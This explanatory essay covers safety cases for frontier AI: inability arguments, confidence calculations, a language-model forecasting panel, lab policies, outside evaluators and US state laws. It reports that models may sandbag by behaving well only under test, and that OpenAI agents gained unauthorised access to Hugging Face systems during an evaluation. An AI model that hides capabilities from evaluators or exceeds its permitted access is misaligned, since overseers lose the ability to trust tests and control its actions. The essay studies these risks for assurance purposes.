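Medical regulators can often measure the failure rate directly. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. A trial of 900 patients compared its results with specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. The device found 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of the others.

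About 200 of the patients had the disease, so the 95% interval for the first figure runs from roughly 82% to 92%. This estimate has a margin and a confidence level, which is the form Jelen and Williams wanted. It holds for patients like those in the trial and for the version of the software used there.

To cover later versions of a device, a manufacturer can send the FDA a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely effects on benefit and risk. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that stay within it without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans depend on tests that can detect when a new version performs worse for some group of patients.

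Specialists can say whether an eye is diseased, but many tasks given to newer AI systems have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues, whose case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, describe how assessors in such situations fall back on arguing that the system is "no worse than baseline". This is reasonable if the baseline is acceptable, but many AI systems replace people or programs that nobody ever formally assessed. If human evaluators choose the wrong supplier one time in five, an AI system that merely matches their accuracy will make mistakes at the same rate while working much faster.

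### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Developers of a general-purpose model have neither a full description of the right behaviour nor a complete list of uses. They can get round this by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, however people use it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. According to Barrett and colleagues, developers of a model that does have the ability must instead show either that outside controls prevent the harm or that the model can be trusted.

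In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a template for such an argument, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). It covers models that might help with cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The argument for this claim has two branches. One is that the model would give attackers no real help with known kinds of attack, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

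In the first branch, the developer identifies how an attacker might use the model, chooses tasks that stand in for those uses, and tests the model on them. The argument rests on a test result, such as the model scoring no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks about finding vulnerabilities. Because the test tasks are easier than real attacks, the developer concludes that a model that can't do them can't carry out the attacks either.

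A major advantage of this reasoning is that it doesn't require understanding how the model works. Its weakness is that it infers what the model is unable to do from what it failed to do in testing. Attackers may have better tools than the evaluators, or their own data for training the model further. An average score can also hide one dangerous skill. Repeating the same test doesn't resolve these problems.

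Barrett and colleagues extended the second branch with hypothetical details to see how far it would hold. In their version, the developer claims it can take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. That requires monitoring to detect the attack within a day, someone to revise the safety case, and the company to shut the model down within a day of finding that the safety claim is false. A sideclaim is that no time is lost between these steps. But attackers work hard to stay undetected, sometimes for months, and executives may hesitate to switch off a product that earns money.

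The same branch needs a limit on the damage an attack could do in seven days. The hypothetical evidence is that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. The NotPetya malware may already contradict this. It spread around the world within hours in June 2017, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, though not all of it fell in the first week. Even if no past attack had exceeded the limit, those attacks were carried out by people, and the developer would still have to explain why attacks with AI will be no worse.

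An inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. No one can use the 2024 template to argue that such a model is harmless, so its developer has to rely on safeguards and show that they work against people who are actively trying to defeat them.

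### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence a fragment of the cyber case would need in its parts. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each:

$$0.993^7\approx 0.952 \qquad\qquad 1-7\times 0.007 = 0.951$$

The first calculation multiplies the confidences and the second adds the doubts. The results agree because the doubts are small. With 95% confidence in each component, they would be only 70% and 65%.

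Probably no one could justify 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. Barrett and colleagues expected such confidence to be harder to justify in larger arguments. Under the first rule, a case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

The result depends on the structure of the argument. The requirement would be less strict if the claim were less sweeping, or if several different lines of evidence supported it and did not share a weakness.

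Even 95% confidence in a safety claim may be too low if the potential harm is severe. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a disastrous attack within a year if the claim is false. The 5% chance that it is false then adds a yearly risk of 0.5%. That is five times the accident rate of a reactor that has to shut down once a year and fails to do so once in 1,000 attempts.

### A panel of language models

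Someone has to estimate how confident we can be in each component, and experts often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.

Their panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They told each copy to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and set the model to give varied answers. The copies estimated the probability of an event in rounds, stopping when the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

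To check the method, they took 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, even though the humans could see more recent news. The panel seemed to do worse when its members disagreed, but this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

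A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would give no information about which events were more likely. The panel gave less extreme answers than the human forecasters, which helps calibration when the humans are overconfident, but it may also have been worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

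Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely various doubts about the cyber template were to prove correct:

| Doubt | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% |
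| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

If these doubts were independent, the chance that none of them was correct would be about one in 3,700. The template is a starting point. Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of the doubts, and the table mainly shows how much work that would take.

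When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, the estimates for each doubt varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is reproducible, which human panels often are not. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Success on the Metaculus questions also may not carry over, because those questions had definite outcomes, while nobody has specified what would count as cyber risks "outpacing" monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human experts, and newer models would probably forecast better, but neither change would define "outpacing".

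### A model that behaves differently when tested

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would also have shown low emissions. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

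An AI model could create the same problem without any engineer intending it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes OpenAI's definition of "sandbagging" as the ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. A model that held back during an evaluation would appear to lack a skill it had, which would undermine an inability argument.

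The effect on confidence is easy to calculate with invented numbers. An assessor begins with three possibilities in mind, then sees 1,000 tests without any dangerous behaviour:

| Possibility | Before the tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | 80% | 94.1% |
| It is dangerous and shows this in one test in 100 | 15% | below 0.001% |
| It is dangerous but behaves well in every test | 5% | 5.9% |

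The tests almost rule out the second possibility and make the third slightly more likely. A million more tests without a failure would leave confidence at 94.1%, because a model that hides its behaviour passes them as easily as a safe one. The failure rate calculated from the zero-failure rule would keep falling, and though correct for behaviour under test, it might be far too low for behaviour in use.

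To become more confident, the assessor needs evidence that would differ between a safe model and one that behaves well only under test. Suppose researchers had an examination that detected nine in ten models of the second kind and never flagged a safe one. A clean result would raise the assessor's confidence to 99.4%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by deliberately training some models to behave well only under test and counting how many the examination caught, much as engineers plant errors in software to check a test oracle. The estimate would be too high if models that developed this behavior on their own were harder to catch.

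Tests can mislead even when the model is not reacting to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company built new evaluations from the failures before it restored limited access. As with aircraft, some failures appeared only in early operation, while the system had few users.

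### What the laboratories do

Developers had begun to adopt safety cases before these incidents. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, the company could deploy a model that reached a danger threshold only if an internal council approved a safety case for it. Under Anthropic's policy that year, the company treated a model as being above a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It treated Claude Opus 4 this way. This rule resembles the default of Britain's nuclear regulator, which gives an operator very little credit for a computer system without a robust justification.

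OpenAI went further in September 2026, during a pause in training its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would extend assurance to training, before the public can use the model. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to hold to the standards of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

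The guidelines include several checks on the people who write the argument, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all training that depends on that case. Developers are also asked to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

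The dissenting report could be the most useful of these measures. Two separate assessments of the same run would show how far apart competent people's estimates are, as the comparison of seven teams did for the ammonia plant, whereas a single agreed document would hide the difference. However, the two teams share an employer and much of the same evidence, so they could agree and both be wrong. The article mentions no maximum acceptable risk or required level of confidence, so each reviewer has to decide what levels are acceptable.

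By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which it had previously only aspired to use, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This follows the logic of staged deployment, since each stage can supply evidence for the next. How much confidence the cases justify depends on their content, and a company that writes, reviews and approves its own argument has a strong incentive to find it convincing.

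### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can check the argument only if they can see the evidence. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Both companies announced arrangements that autumn.

Anthropic gave such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential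 information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this access can find out what no published document would reveal, such as whether a company ran ten tests and reported only the best one. They can estimate the risk themselves as well as judge the company's estimate. Of the arrangements in place in late 2026, theirs has the best chance of producing warranted confidence.

The limits on scope matter as much as those on publication. Four engineers who built an assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider found six places where one branch of the case depended on another. If four organisations each examine one part of a model's safety, all four could give sound verdicts and still miss a danger that arises from how the parts interact. When a report is redacted, readers cannot tell whether the missing passages would have weakened its conclusion. A delayed report may describe a model that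 people have already been using for months.

During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, gained unauthorised access to systems operated by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people described the agents as having gone rogue. Singh thinks this description obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible, and argues that governing agents requires companies to act on what investigators find. There was a similar failure to act on evidence with the Nimrod, whose maintenance records showed dozens of fuel leaks a year but were never used to correct the safety case.

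### California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their own risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, so disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report says that California still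 needs to strengthen the organisations that check companies' claims.

SB 53 inspired similar laws elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

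Companies already publish documents to meet such laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models that the company has released, but it covers the company's internal use of models only in some cases, for risks that arise when models circumvent oversight. It describes how OpenAI assesses risk, but a reader would need the assessment itself and its evidence to judge how far to believe the result for a particular model.

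| Arrangement | Does it yield a risk estimate? | Does it yield confidence in the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September guidelines | Yes, including a second one in the dissenting report | Some, from internal challenge |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Possibly, within their scope | Yes, if they can examine and publish enough |
| California and New York laws | Only the companies' own | Little, unless officials check the claims |
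| Illinois law | Only the companies' own | Perhaps from 2028, depending on what auditors examine |

If the Illinois auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will not find out whether its risk estimate is right. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification mandatory, and Singh reports that OpenAI supports this provision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules. A regulator that did so would at least receive both the risk estimate and the reasoning behind it.

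### Does safety engineering need a science of AI first?

Austin Long, a doctoral student and safety researcher at York, doubts that the borrowed methods work for highly capable systems. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who tries to apply them immediately runs into unsolved scientific questions in "agent foundations", the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions.

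The trouble starts with the first step, in which engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts they control. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't influence. The boundary is fairly obvious for a shutdown function but much less so for an agent. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could have drawn the boundary around its own evaluation, and the agents' actions would have crossed it.

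Next, engineers state the conditions under which the system has to be safe. A driverless taxi might be approved for certain streets in dry weather. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits, because its users can bring it any problem. Engineers also usually consider harm from intended use and leave deliberate misuse to others, but a cyber safety case is entirely about misuse. Someone could define narrower conditions for a model, but a highly capable one might act outside them in ways its developers had not imagined.

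Long's objection is strongest against a claim that a very capable model is safe in general, and weaker against modest claims about a known version in a restricted setting. The makers of the eye test had no theory of how their software recognised disease, but a trial was enough to establish how often it was wrong. The trial was convincing because the test patients resembled the later ones and the software had no way of treating them differently. Nobody knows how to establish the second condition for a model that might recognise a test, so the missing science matters in that case.

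Others at York are trying to adapt the methods. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and re-examine its foundations. Lee and colleagues see a safety case partly as a discipline that forces people to turn vague worries into explicit claims they can compare with evidence. Barrett and colleagues' experience supports this view. They found it very hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying improved the safety case by exposing sideclaims such as the one about delays before a shutdown.

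A safety argument can look nearly complete and reassure people who should remain worried. For example, it might have 99 sound steps and one scientific question that nobody can answer, yet most of the risk could depend on that question. Reviewers can guard against this by not treating an unresolved doubt as a small reduction in overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby already apply this rule to significant defeaters.

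Assurance also requires a company that is willing to report that its safety case has failed. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that a convincing case for very powerful AI would need, among many other things, security strong enough to stop the world's most capable state hackers from stealing the model. Anyone who stole it could run it without its safeguards, so every claim that relied on those safeguards would fail. A developer that could not show such security would have to leave that part of the argument unsupported. Regulators could still learn a good deal from an incomplete case, since they could see which claim had failed before deciding whether to let the work continue.
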